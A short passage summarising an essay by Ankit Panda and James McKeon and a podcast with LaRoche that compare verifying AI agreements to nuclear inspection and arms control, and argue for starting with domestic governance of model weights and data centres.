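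In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay with James McKeon, the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda (2026) says that people who want to verify AI agreements often confuse two kinds of nuclear inspection. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. Arms control treaties let governments check each other's promises about weapons, sometimes with intrusive inspections and sometimes with distant sensors, such as those that detect nuclear tests. Checking what a company does with its rented chips resembles the IAEA's job, while checking whether the United States and China are both keeping to a limit on training is closer to arms control. Each country would worry that the other's inspectors were spying.

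Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, though technology also set limits. Iran's uncounted uranium fits that view, since inspectors know how to measure it but can't get in. Panda and McKeon still recommend preparing the technical methods for AI now, before any agreement seems likely.

In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Domestic governance is also a practical place to start for weights, because vetting staff and guarding data centres still work without any control of chips, and a government can require its own companies to do both without waiting for a treaty.
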